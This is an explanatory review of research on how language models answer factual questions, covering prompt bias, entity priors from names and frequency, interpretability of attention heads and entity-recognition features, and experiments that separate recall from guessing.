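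Prompt bias also casts doubt on attempts to find better templates. LAMA tested where people had worked with the template "[X] used to work in [Y]", and BERT was right 11% of the time. Accuracy rose to 40% with "[X] was born in [Y]", even though that template states a different relation. It apparently did better because its default answers were closer to the most common work locations in the test. Across three collections of templates, the ones with higher scores also had default answers closer to LAMA's distribution.

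Cao and colleagues reasonably concluded that models like BERT were not reliable stores of facts, but their results also show that BERT was using the subject. On WIKI-UNI, the most common answer to a relation covers an average of only 1.68% of the facts, so giving the same answer every time would score less than 2%. BERT scored nearly ten times that. Some of the drop from 30% to 16% may also be because a test with evenly spread answers probably contains more obscure places, about which BERT may have learned fewer facts.

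### Adding up the subject and the wording

*Summing Up the Facts* traces the contributions of subject and wording inside a model. The study covers 106 prompts about ten relations, mainly in Pythia-2.8B. The researchers calculated what each component added to a word's score. They also divided the contribution of each attention head, one of the separate units in an attention layer, according to the tokens it drew information from. They found four kinds of component:

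- *Subject heads* draw on the name and raise the scores of its attributes, even irrelevant ones. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raises the score for "basketball".
- *Relation heads* draw on the wording and raise many answers of the right kind, such as a range of countries, with little regard to the subject.
- *Mixed heads* do both.
- MLP layers at the last token act much like relation heads.

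The correct answer can score highest even if no single component identifies it, because it is the only word that gets substantial support from both the subject and the relation. The following invented scores show how this could work for "The Colosseum is in the country of".

| Candidate | From the subject | From the wording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Rome | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| France | 0 | 3 | 3 |
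| Spain | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Italy scores highest overall without being first in either column. If these were the only candidates, softmax would give Italy a probability of 63% and Rome 23%.

Now suppose the question is about a little-known amphitheatre in Italy, for which the subject's contributions are only a quarter as large. Italy's total is 0.75 + 2 = 2.75, which is less than France's 3, so the model answers incorrectly even though it holds information that favours Italy. With a different wording that gave France a default score of 2.5 instead of 3 and changed nothing else, the model would answer correctly. If the question were about an equally obscure amphitheatre in France, the original wording could produce the right answer even if the subject contributed nothing.

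The opposite error is also possible. If the wording were vaguer and contributed only a quarter as much, Italy would score 3.5 and Rome would score 4. Rome is correctly associated with the Colosseum, but it isn't a country.

Pythia's actual rankings resemble the example. Its top three answers were Italy, Albania and Rome for the Colosseum, and France, Belgium and Paris for the Eiffel Tower. Averaged over all prompts, subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%, excluding several components that lowered the score. These shares do not measure how much information each kind of component holds about the fact. A relation head that adds 2 points to every country helps Italy beat Rome but not France.

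The researchers also removed the direct contribution of each kind of component. For questions about countries, removing the subject heads raised the model's prediction error from 0.51 to about 1.8, and removing the relation heads raised it to about 4.1. For questions about sports, removing the subject heads raised the error by only 17%, while removing the mixed heads or the MLP layers raised it much more.

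The division into four kinds is partly a matter of definition. The study counts a head as a subject head if at least ten times as much of its contribution comes from the subject as from the wording, and a different cut-off would move some heads into another group. The prompts are mostly about categories with common names, such as sports and countries, and the study kept only prompts for which the right answer was among the model's top ten.

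The division was less clear in the larger Pythia-6.9B. One head drew only on the words "plays the sport of", yet it favoured basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham. When the researchers blocked information from passing from the name to those words, the head favoured the same sports for every athlete. The model had evidently moved information about the athlete to the relation words before the head drew on them. Larger models may therefore select an answer only partly by adding separate contributions.

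### Rewording the question

If the wording of a question favours certain answers by default, rewording it should change a model's answers. The ParaRel dataset (Elazar et al., 2021) tests this with several handwritten templates for each relation. In *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024) point out that some of these templates differ very little, such as "[X] works as [Y]" and "[X], who works as [Y]". Their dataset, MyriadLAMA, has 4,100 templates for LAMA's 41 relations. They wrote five for each relation, had GPT-4 paraphrase each one 19 times and checked the results by hand. They also varied the names of the subjects.

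Zhao and colleagues calculated accuracy in three ways: by averaging over all templates, by using the best template for each relation, and by counting a fact as correct if any template produced the right answer. Some of the tests included four examples, which were other facts about the same relation written with the same template.

| Model | Average (%) | Best template per relation (%) | Best template per fact (%) |
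|---|---|---|---|
| A version of BERT-large | 13.6 | 45.0 | 66.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, no examples | 34.3 | 71.0 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, four examples | 72.7 | 77.3 | 86.3 |
| Phi-3-small, no examples | 42.6 | 68.3 | 86.4 |
| Phi-3-small, four examples | 66.1 | 71.8 | 83.5 |

Zhao and colleagues take the last column as an approximate upper limit on the facts a model contains, and the gap between the columns as a sign that models store more facts than any one template can retrieve. That is probably true, but choosing the best template for each fact also lets lucky guesses count as knowledge. If a relation had 100 templates, each with an independent 1% chance of producing the right answer by accident, at least one would succeed for about 63% of facts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63), and the actual number of templates per relation is about 100.

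Real templates are not independent, but prompt bias also produces correct answers by luck. If the birthplace templates have 20 different default cities, at least one template will give the right answer for anyone born in one of those cities, even if the model has learned nothing about that person. A useful control would be to pick a wrong answer of the same type for each fact and count how often at least one template produces it. Without such a control, BERT's rise from 13.6% to 66.4% is weak evidence of how many facts it had stored. Choosing the best template for each relation is less prone to luck, but it can favour a template whose default answers happen to match the test, as with "was born in" for work locations.

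The examples make wording matter much less. For Llama 3, they reduced the gap between the average and the best template from 37 points to 5. Some of that improvement came from format, because without examples the model often didn't answer in one word as instructed. Cao and colleagues found that examples also helped BERT choose an answer of the right type, such as a city, but not the right answer within that type. A prompt can convey the relation through examples alone, as in a list that pairs Albert Einstein with Germany and Isaac Newton with England before asking about Marie Curie. Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, proved that a one-layer transformer can learn to infer a relation from such pairs.

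Even with four examples, Llama 3 gave matching answers to two different prompts about the same fact only 40% of the time. But this figure must understate the agreement. If every fact had one correct answer and the model was right 72.7% of the time on average, at least 53% of the pairs would match (0.727² = 0.53). MyriadLAMA accepts several answers to many questions, so two answers can differ and both be right.

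### Do newer models still guess from the wording?

Default answers can't explain most of what newer models get right. Always giving the most common answer for each relation gets about 22% of facts right on LAMA. Llama 3 8B, when given examples, scored 73% on MyriadLAMA, which derives from a filtered version of LAMA. The larger Llama 3 70B reached 82% on a smaller set of templates. Calderon and colleagues found that rephrasing made no significant difference to overall scores, which also fits this conclusion.

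But these results are about overall accuracy, and prompt bias could still decide many individual answers. In the additive account, defaults matter most when the subject contributes little, so they should have the most influence on rare facts. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Calderon and colleagues used a test with evenly spread answers, such as WIKI-UNI. Repeating the WIKI-UNI comparison on a current model, with facts grouped by how often they occur in training text, would show whether the wording's influence has faded in general or only for well-known subjects.

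### Questions with several right answers

Adding up the contributions from the subject and the wording is enough for a question with one answer, but not for a request for three Chinese cities. If the totals were 6 for Beijing, 5 for Shanghai and 4 for Guangzhou at every step, the model would name Beijing three times.

In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) studied how Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct avoid this. They asked the models for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. They used the same method as the logit lens to see what the attention and MLP layers added to each answer's score.

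At every step, attention in the middle layers first brought information about the subject to the last token. From the middle layers onwards, MLP layers raised the scores of all three answers, including those the model had already given. Starting around layer 28 of 32, attention to the earlier answers lowered their scores, and the MLP layers strengthened this effect. In the invented example, subtracting 3 from Beijing's score after the model has named it would leave Shanghai with the highest score.

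To test where these effects came from, Yan and Jia stopped the last token from attending to particular words. When they blocked attention to the subject, the MLP layers promoted all three answers less. Blocking attention to the earlier answers made the MLP layers suppress those answers less, but also promote new ones less. An answer already on the list therefore seems to be both something the model avoids repeating and a cue for related answers, much as listing the earlier kings of Nepal helped a model name the tenth.

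Yan and Jia analysed only lists in which all three answers were correct. For songs and films, such lists made up 10–15% of cases, partly because of strict scoring and outdated answer lists. They also used one prompt wording for each model and topic. Their main measurements tracked the subject and the three answers the model gave, without comparing them to wrong answers such as cities in other countries. The answers lost support when the model couldn't attend to the subject, which shows that some of the boost was specific to the country, but some of it may have gone to well-known cities everywhere.

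## Entity priors: guessing from names, types and familiarity

The default answers that a question's wording favours are the same for every subject. A model can also guess from clues in the subject itself. An *entity prior* is an expectation about an entity that comes from its name, type or frequency and not from the particular fact asked for. Entity priors have several sources:

- *Words inside the name.* "Apple Watch" contains the name of its maker. Such clues can mislead, since Panama hats come from Ecuador.
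- *The apparent origin of a personal name.* "Lindgren" looks Swedish.
- *Similarity to better-known entities.* A model that has learned about the Japanese politician Kakuei Tanaka may expect another Tanaka to be Japanese too.
- *Entity type.* If a model has learned only that someone plays professional ice hockey, Canada is a sensible guess for the country of birth.
- *Frequency.* If a description could fit two physicists, the one who appears more often in the training text is the safer guess.

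These sources overlap. A model may treat a surname as Swedish only because most of the people with that surname it has learned about are Swedes.

### What a name is worth

A name can be strong evidence even when a model has learned nothing about the person. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each country after seeing the name:

P(country | name) is proportional to P(name | country) × P(country)

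The numbers in this example are invented. They describe a million people mentioned in a model's training text.

| Country of birth | People | Share named Lindgren | Expected Lindgrens | Probability given the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 20,000 | 1 in 500 | 40 | 86% |
| United States | 300,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 6 | 13% |
| Elsewhere | 680,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.68 | 1% |

Adding the name Lindgren raises the probability of Sweden from 2% to 86%. A model that answered "Sweden" for every Lindgren would be confident, consistent across rewordings and usually right, even if it had not learned where any of them was born.

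The answers to more precise questions are harder to guess. If a quarter of the Swedish-born people in the text were born in Stockholm, a person named Lindgren would have only a 21% chance of being born there. Astrid Lindgren was born near the small town of Vimmerby, which no one could work out from her name.

The example also suggests why a model might not store the country separately for each person. For a Lindgren born in Sweden, specifying the country takes log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits, without the name, but only about 0.2 bits with it. Storing a fact that the name already predicts therefore reduces the training loss very little. Storing the exceptions reduces it more, since specifying the country for a Lindgren born in the United States still takes about 3 bits with the name.

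Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. For Sweden against the United States, the sum (in natural logarithms) is

log(20,000 / 300,000) + log(50,000 / 500) = −2.7 + 4.6 = 1.9

A model's scores also add up, so a name can add points to "Sweden" just as a question's wording can. If one Lindgren was born in Chicago, and a weak memory of this fact adds 1 point to "United States", Sweden still leads by 0.9 and the model gives the wrong answer. A memory that added 3 points would put the United States ahead by 1.1.

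### Taking away the helpful names

*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) reports that BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais. That answer is less impressive because the model also gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. For three other French-speaking actors, it gave Albanian (Orane Demazis), Spanish (Sylvia Lopez) and English (Annick Alane).

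To measure how much such guesses contributed to BERT's score on LAMA, they used two filters to remove questions containing names that hint at the answer. The first deleted every question whose answer appears inside the subject's name, such as "Fiat Multipla is produced by", where the answer is "Fiat". This removed 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers.

The second filter removed questions about nationality, language, and places of birth and death when BERT could guess the answer from the person's name. For Jean Marais, BERT completed the sentence "Jean is a common name in the following language:" and then the same sentence with "Marais". If French was among the top three answers for either name, the filter deleted the question. This removed more than half of the questions about nationality and native language. The remaining questions form a benchmark called LAMA-UHN, for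 "unhelpful names".

For comparison, they built a version of BERT that received no names. They took vectors that another program had learned for 2.7 million Wikipedia pages and fitted a linear map from these to BERT's token space. They then replaced the tokens of Jean Marais's name with the mapped vector for his page, leaving the rest of BERT unchanged. The scores are percentages of correct answers, averaged over relations.

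| Model | All questions | After the first filter | After both filters (LAMA-UHN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 29.2 | 22.3 | 20.2 |
| BERT-large | 30.6 | 24.6 | 23.0 |
| BERT-base with entity vectors | 29.1 | 29.2 | 28.2 |

The version with entity vectors did almost as well on the remaining questions as on the full set, so BERT's loss probably came mainly from the names, not from the remaining questions being harder. Over three quarters of BERT-base's drop came from the first filter, so names that contain the answer mattered more to the average score than foreign-sounding ones. But the second filter affected only seven relations, and for some of those it removed most of the questions.

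The filters identify facts that BERT could have guessed, so they may also remove facts it had stored. They also miss some clues. The second filter tests first names and surnames separately, although the full name may be more revealing than either part. Saynova and colleagues, who used both filters, found signs that models also guess from the names of things other than people, but they had no suitable filter for these. Because the second filter relies on BERT's own associations, it may not suit a newer model.

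A model that uses entity vectors may also be guessing. An actor's vector, learned from Wikipedia, might resemble those of other French actors, which would be enough for the model to produce "French" without any record of the actor's native language.

### Matching by similarity

In *Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?*, Dufter, Kassner and Schütze (2021) tested how well similarity alone could answer LAMA questions. They trained fastText, an older and much simpler method that learns one fixed vector per word or word-piece, on Wikipedia. They then gave it only the subject of each question and took the candidate answer with the most similar vector. For "Paris is the capital of", the method received "Paris" and a list of countries, but no indication that the question was about capitals.

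With a vocabulary of a million entries, this method was right 41.2% of the time on LAMA. BERT-base, which read the whole sentence and chose from the same candidates, scored 39.6%. On LAMA-UHN, this method scored 33.4% and BERT-base scored 30.7%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 22.0% on LAMA and 23.7% on LAMA-UHN. The large vocabulary was essential because it gave many more names their own vector. With 30,000 entries, fastText scored only 16.4% on LAMA.

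Dufter and colleagues suggest that BERT may work in much the same way, by finding the most similar entity of the right type. Equal scores only weakly support this, because two different methods can reach the same average by answering different questions correctly. The candidate lists, which averaged 151 answers, also helped fastText by including only answers of the right type, which it would have had trouble identifying by itself.

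The result is more damaging to LAMA as a test of stored relations, because a method that ignores the relation matched BERT. Such a method can distinguish where someone was born from where they died only when the candidate lists differ. But the similarity it uses does contain factual information. The vectors for Paris and France are close because texts about one often mention the other, which is information about Paris itself and not a guess from how its name looks. The vectors just don't record how the two are related.

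### What newer models can tell from a name

Recent models can infer a good deal from a name. Ming, Shi and Hu (2026), in *NameBERT*, gave GPT-5 the full names of researchers and asked it to choose each person's country from a list of 99. They used at most 50 names per country, so the model could not score well by favouring large countries. GPT-5 was right 58.6% of the time, compared with about 1% for random guessing. When they merged the countries into 12 groups, its accuracy rose to 79.1%. Many of its mistakes were between countries that share names. "Andrey Ivanov", for example, appears in both Russia and Ukraine.

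The labels in this test came from the researchers' institutions, so a Chinese physicist working in Paris could count as French. The real accuracy may therefore be somewhat higher.

Ming and colleagues also trained a small classifier on 1.3 million names. The name "Y. Wang" appeared in 14 countries in their data, with 56.5% of cases in China. The classifier predicted China with 55.3% confidence, which is close to what Bayes' rule gives.

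In *Who Does This Name Remind You of?*, Inoshita (2026) had a language model reach a nationality through similar, better-known people. One prompt asked for up to four real people with the same or a similar name, mainly politicians, scientists and other public figures, and another did the same for sport and entertainment. The nationalities of these people then served as votes. On a task with 99 countries, this method reached 81.7%, well above asking the model for the nationality directly. (The test differs from the one for GPT-5, so the two percentages are not comparable.)

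This method uses stored facts about other people to form a prior about one person. It also makes guessing hard to distinguish from recall, because if the name belongs to someone famous, the model may retrieve facts about that person directly. For someone obscure, a correct nationality is weak evidence that a current model has stored anything about them.

### Frequent and rare entities

Saynova and colleagues summarise two 2023 studies, by Kandpal and colleagues and by Mallen and colleagues, as finding that models are less likely to know facts that are rare in their training text. Mallen and colleagues used Wikipedia page views to estimate how often a model had encountered an entity. Saynova and colleagues applied this measure to the 1,209 prompts often used to study recall in GPT-2 XL, and judged that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised the fact.

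In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in newer models. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 academic papers and asked for the authors. The error rate was the share of all names in the true and generated lists that appeared in only one of them. For papers with at most two citations, it was above 98% in all three models. For the most cited papers, it fell to 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude. Each doubling of the citation count reduced the odds of an error by about a third, even after the researchers accounted for field, year, title length and number of authors.

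These results mostly concern how well models learn facts, which is not itself a prior. Frequency acts as a prior when it leads a model to choose a well-known entity over the one that fits the question. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors. They wrote descriptions that fit two similar scientists, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked models to choose between the two. Across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Models made many of these errors even when they answered questions about the relevant facts correctly.

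Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to associations that are common in training text. In their illustration, a model has to choose whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein is the physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity, and it picks Einstein. A prior in favour of the more famous physicist would explain this, but so would a strong link between Einstein and relativity if the model ignored the word "not". Their mathematical argument doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because it assumes that the rest of the prompt does not change which candidate is more plausible.

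Frequency also affects how firmly a model keeps to its answer when a prompt contradicts it. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a model's answers about an entity shifted on average across 600 added statements, such as a false claim about a country's capital. In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, answers about familiar entities shifted less.

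*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested a similar effect on 31 models, using prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" In 17 of the models, countries with frequently used names were more likely to get the memorised capital rather than the one in the prompt. The effect was absent in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. These models trained on 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia, so they may have learned even the rarer capitals well. The paper's estimates of word frequency may also match Qwen's training text poorly. Rewording the question alone could change how often a model gave the memorised answer by up to 95 percentage points, so none of these figures is a fixed property of a model.

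### The names that models invent

When a model has to produce a name it can't recall, its errors reveal something about its priors. In the experiment on academic papers, the prompt left no option to decline, so the models filled the gaps with invented authors. Overall, the mix of these names was close to that of real researchers. Chinese names, for example, made up 17.3% of the invented authors and 16.2% of the authors in the data. The models drew on a slightly skewed set of distinct names, in which English, Korean and Japanese names were over-represented and Russian and French ones under-represented. (Zhong and colleagues inferred these groups from surnames, which is a rough method.)

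The models also seem to estimate how many authors a paper has. For papers with a single author, they produced an average of 2.5 names, of which 2.3 were wrong. For papers with eleven or more authors, they produced 10 names, of which 7 were wrong.

GPT-4o could often recognise a paper's authors after failing to name them. Given four lists of authors from the same broad field, it chose the right one far more often than chance, even for papers with at most two citations. Zhong and colleagues conclude that it had stored the authors but couldn't retrieve them. Some of this success could come from entity priors. If a model has learned that a researcher works on zebrafish, it can match that researcher to a paper on zebrafish without having stored who wrote it. Accuracy fell when the wrong options included a real collaborator of the first author, as expected if the model was matching researchers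 to topics, but it stayed well above chance.

The names a model gives invented people are a poor guide to what it predicts about real people. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) show that models asked to make up experts reuse the same few names. Claude models favoured Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, often together, while Gemini models favoured Aris Thorne. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that 16.6% of the named characters in French stories were called Leo, a name given to 0.7% of French babies.

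### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

Familiarity can also determine whether a model answers. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs to find out how models distinguish familiar entities from unfamiliar ones. They called an entity known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and unknown if it got all of them wrong. They acknowledge that lucky guesses could make an entity count as known.

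They then used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few vectors, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. Some latents were active almost exclusively on known entities and others on unknown ones. One of the unknown-entity latents was active on the made-up names "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" (given as a film) and "Turquoise Submarine" (given as a Beatles song).

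Adding a large multiple of the unknown-entity latent to the hidden states of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B made it decline to answer nearly every question, even about a famous player. Adding the known-entity latent made it invent details about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown.

Other researchers traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. In conversations, a group of features that lead to "I can't answer" is active by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for known entities suppress this group, and the model answers "Basketball". Nothing suppresses the group for Michael Batkin, an unknown name, so the model declines. When the researchers boosted the known-entity features, the model named a sport for Batkin anyway.

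This mechanism can fail when a model recognises a name but has not learned the relevant fact. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Features for known entities were weakly active, and the model declined to answer when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough. Recognising his name seems to have let the model attempt an answer, and an entity prior may then have supplied a plausible one.

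The evidence that models normally decide this way is weaker than the evidence that researchers can make them do so. The experiments on Claude often needed changes much larger than the features' natural activity. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) examined the same problem in Gemma 2 2B. Adding the unknown-entity latent at the original strength raised the share of unanswered questions from 33% to 79%, but setting it to a high value within its natural range raised the share by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

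They also compared questions that used an entity's common name with questions that used a rare one, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F" for the same video game. Accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common names. Copying the whole hidden state from the common name into the question with the rare name raised accuracy by 10.6 points, while copying only the value of the known-entity latent had no effect. The benefit of the common name therefore comes from information in the hidden state that this latent alone doesn't capture.

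Recognition can also develop long before reliable recall. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion weights on famous, obscure and invented athletes. Simple measures of the concentration of activity in the MLP layers separated famous names from the others almost perfectly, even in the smallest model. By a strict standard, that model gave fully correct answers for none of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest did so for 19. The models almost never used this signal to hold back. Of 2,520 answers, two were refusals and one was hedged.

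*When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, also claimed to recognise 14–20% of made-up names as specific people.

### Does a reliable guess count as knowledge?

If a model answers "Sweden" for Lindgren because of her name, it knows the fact by Petroni and colleagues' definition, which considers only the answer. One argument for this definition is that names are usually connected to the facts they suggest. The Multipla is called a Fiat because Fiat made it, and parents often choose names from their own language. We would ordinarily say that someone who reads "Fiat" on a car and concludes that Fiat built it knows this, so it seems unfair to hold a model to a higher standard.

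The case against counting such guesses as knowledge rests on what happens when the name misleads. BERT's answer for Daniel Ceccaldi was Italian although he was French, and a method that relies on names would give the same answer whichever was true. Philosophers discuss a similar problem with lotteries. The owner of one ticket in a million can be almost certain that it will lose, yet many would deny that the owner knows this before the draw, because the evidence would be the same if the ticket were about to win. Saynova and colleagues note that most scholars who formally study knowledge want to exclude guesswork.

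This objection still applies when average accuracy is high, because the errors are concentrated among people whose names don't match their histories, such as migrants' children and people who took a spouse's surname. In the invented example, a model that always answers "Sweden" is right for 86% of Lindgrens but wrong for every one born in the United States.

Separating two claims resolves much of the disagreement. The first is that the model in the example has learned something true about Lindgrens in general, and would be using that knowledge well if it answered "probably Sweden" with 86% confidence. The second is that it has not learned where any particular Lindgren was born. The first may be enough for someone who only needs a good estimate, but the second is decisive for the question of how models store facts. If the training text had stated that Astrid Lindgren was born in Norway, a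 model that had stored the fact would answer "Norway", while a model relying on her name would still answer "Sweden".

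## Experiments that tell the accounts apart

A correct answer fits every account of how models store facts, so researchers need situations in which the accounts predict different answers. The table gives idealised predictions for five such situations.

| Source of the answer | Reworded question | Reversed question | Invented subject | Misleading name | Supporting documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
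| Recited sentence | Often fails | Fails | Nothing to recite | Right answer | Fails once the memorised copies are gone |
| Association in the weights | Same answer | Often fails | No confident answer | Right answer | Fails once every statement of the fact is gone |
| Default for the wording | Answer may change | A different default | Same default | Same default | Little change |
| Guess from the name | Same answer | A typical name, rarely the right one | Confident answer | Wrong answer | Little change |

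Associative and geometric memories share a row because these tests barely separate them, although their typical errors differ.

None of the five tests separates all four sources. Rewording the prompt can reveal a recited sentence or a default answer, but it doesn't distinguish a guess based on the name from a stored association. Using an invented subject or a misleading name reveals the guess. Removing documents from the training data gives the most direct evidence of where an answer came from, but it requires training the model again. An answer can also have several sources, so an experiment will often lower its probability without changing which answer the model gives.

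### Three statistics of the training text

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to estimate what retraining would show without doing any. They studied how three statistics of the training text affect the answers of BERT and similar models:

- *Exact sentence:* whether the text contains the completed prompt word for word.
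- *Template with object:* whether an object is the one that most often fills the template, regardless of the subject.
- *Subject with object:* whether an object is the one that most often shares a sentence with the subject, regardless of the relation.

These correspond roughly to recitation, default answers, and a loose association that ignores what the question asks.

The statistics are correlated with each other and with the truth, so counting how often BERT's answers match each one would not isolate its effect. For example, Paris and France often share a sentence partly because Paris is the capital of France. Elazar and colleagues therefore drew a *causal graph*, a diagram with an arrow from each factor to whatever it directly affects. In simplified form, the true facts affect how often a subject and object appear together. Those counts, the facts and the templates all affect the sentences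 in the training text, which affect the trained model. The model and the prompt then produce the prediction. Where the graph has no arrow, the researchers assume no direct effect.

The graph determines which other variables, Z, they must hold constant to estimate the effect of a statistic X on a prediction Y:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

"do(X)" means setting X by intervention rather than observing it. For the effect of the subject appearing with the object, Z is the number of sentences the two share, grouped into five ranges. The researchers compared the object that appeared most often with the subject to the one that appeared second most often. For the web browser Safari, these were Apple, with 269 shared sentences, and Google, with 256.

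Invented numbers can illustrate the formula. Suppose there are two ranges of shared-sentence counts, each containing half of the pairs. In the high range, the model predicts the most frequent partner 60% of the time and the runner-up 30% of the time. In the low range, it predicts them 20% and 10% of the time. If 80% of the most frequent partners but only 20% of the runners-up fall in the high range, the raw averages are 52% and 14%, a difference of 38 points. Weighting the ranges equally gives averages of 40% and 20%, so the estimated effect of being the most frequent partner is 20 points. The other 18 points of the raw difference came from the number of shared sentences.

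Elazar and colleagues also wrote 194 templates that take the same type of answer but express a different relation, such as "[X] was sold to [Y]". In one of their examples, a model completes "Paris is not the capital of" with "France", so its answer depends only on the subject.

The table shows the estimated effects in percentage points. All the models trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books.

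| Model | Exact sentence | Template with object | Subject with object |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 3.0 | 12.4 | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 4.1 | 9.3 | 19.8 |
| Average of 25 retrained BERT-base models | 3.7 | 9.1 | 17.8 |
| ALBERT-base | 5.4 | 3.1 | 14.5 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 4.9 | 6.5 | 16.5 |
| RoBERTa-base, retrained | 5.4 | 16.6 | 5.8 |

By this estimate, being the subject's most frequent partner makes an object 18.5 points more likely to be BERT-base's answer. A model that always answered correctly would show effects of only 0 to 1.6 points, so accuracy doesn't explain the results. Models with random weights also showed effects close to zero, except for template with object. Those effects ranged from −3.5 to 3.6 points, so ALBERT-base's 3.1 could be noise.

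The small effect of exact sentences is some evidence against recitation as the main source of BERT's answers. The true effect may be larger, because a sentence with one extra comma did not count as a match. Effects also varied widely between relations. In the 25 BERT models, the effect of the subject and object appearing together was about 58 points for manufacturers and for capitals, but under 2 points for birthplaces. For religion, the effect of the exact sentence was 42 points.

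All of this assumes that the graph includes everything that affects both a statistic and the prediction, which no test can confirm. The graph seems to omit the effect of names. The name "Fiat Multipla" puts "Fiat" next to the subject in the training text and also reveals the answer, so it could inflate the effect for manufacturers.

Elazar and colleagues conclude that the models rely on shallow heuristics and generalise poorly. The results for subject with object allow a milder reading, in which BERT has stored the link between Safari and Apple but can't tell when a prompt is asking for something else. Models that learn from the same text can still use different shortcuts. In RoBERTa, the wording mattered more than the subject, possibly because BERT and ALBERT were also trained on a task involving pairs of sentences and RoBERTa wasn't.

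### Sorting answers before tracing them

Causal tracing had linked recall to the middle MLP layers, using prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. Saynova and colleagues repeated the experiment after sorting prompts by how the model had probably reached its answer. Their method, called PRISM, applies three criteria:

1. *Is the model completing a fact?* The prompt must state a subject and a relation, and the answer must be of the right type, such as a place for a birthplace.
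2. *Is the model confident?* The answer must be among its top three predictions for at least five wordings of the question.
3. *Is the answer free of shortcuts?* Filters look for an answer that appears inside the subject's name, that the name suggests, or that the wording produces even when "he", "she" or "it" replaces the subject. Wikipedia page views serve as an estimate of whether the model has memorised facts about the subject.

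These criteria define four scenarios.

| Scenario | How the researchers chose examples | Example from GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Generic text | Wikipedia sentences cut off before an ordinary word | "Nara also enjoyed success in" → "the" |
| Guesswork | Real but obscure subjects, with an answer that appears for only one wording | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → "Russia" (correct: Berlin) |
| Heuristics | Invented subjects, with a consistent answer and one detected clue | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of" → "Ukraine" |
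| Exact recall | Well-known subjects, with a consistent, correct answer and no detected clue | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" |

Saynova and colleagues built separate collections covering seven relations for GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, and traced 1,000 examples of each scenario. They divided each effect by the drop in probability that the added noise caused, so that confident answers would not dominate the averages.

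Only exact recall showed a clear peak in the middle MLP layers at the subject's last token. The late layers at the end of the prompt mattered most for generic text and guesswork, and no single position was decisive for heuristics. But when the researchers mixed 330 cases of recall, 340 of heuristics and 330 of guesswork, the average again showed a peak at the subject's last token, so a result that held for a third of the examples looked general. The Llama models gave similar results.

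This supports the claim that middle MLP layers take part in recall, since the peak became clearer in the examples most likely to involve recall. It also shows that we can infer little about any particular answer from a peak in an average.

The researchers then stopped the last token in GPT-2 XL from attending to either the subject or the other words. The figures show how far the probability of the answer fell.

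| Scenario | Subject blocked (%) | Other words blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 80 | 15–45 |
| Guesswork | 40 | 50 |
| Heuristics | About 0 | 20 |
| Generic text | 7 | 50 |

Geva and colleagues had earlier blocked the subject in prompts that they hadn't sorted into recall and guesswork. The probability of the answer fell by up to 60%, which is between the figures for recall and guesswork. Saynova and colleagues suggest that the earlier results averaged over the two.

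The near-zero figure for heuristics combines two kinds of shortcut. When the answer came from the wording, blocking the subject made it more probable, as expected if the subject only interfered. When the answer came from a person's name, blocking the subject lowered its probability only slightly, which is puzzling because a guess from a name has to use the name. Information about the name may have already moved to the words after it, a route that *Summing Up the Facts* found in Pythia and that this experiment doesn't block.

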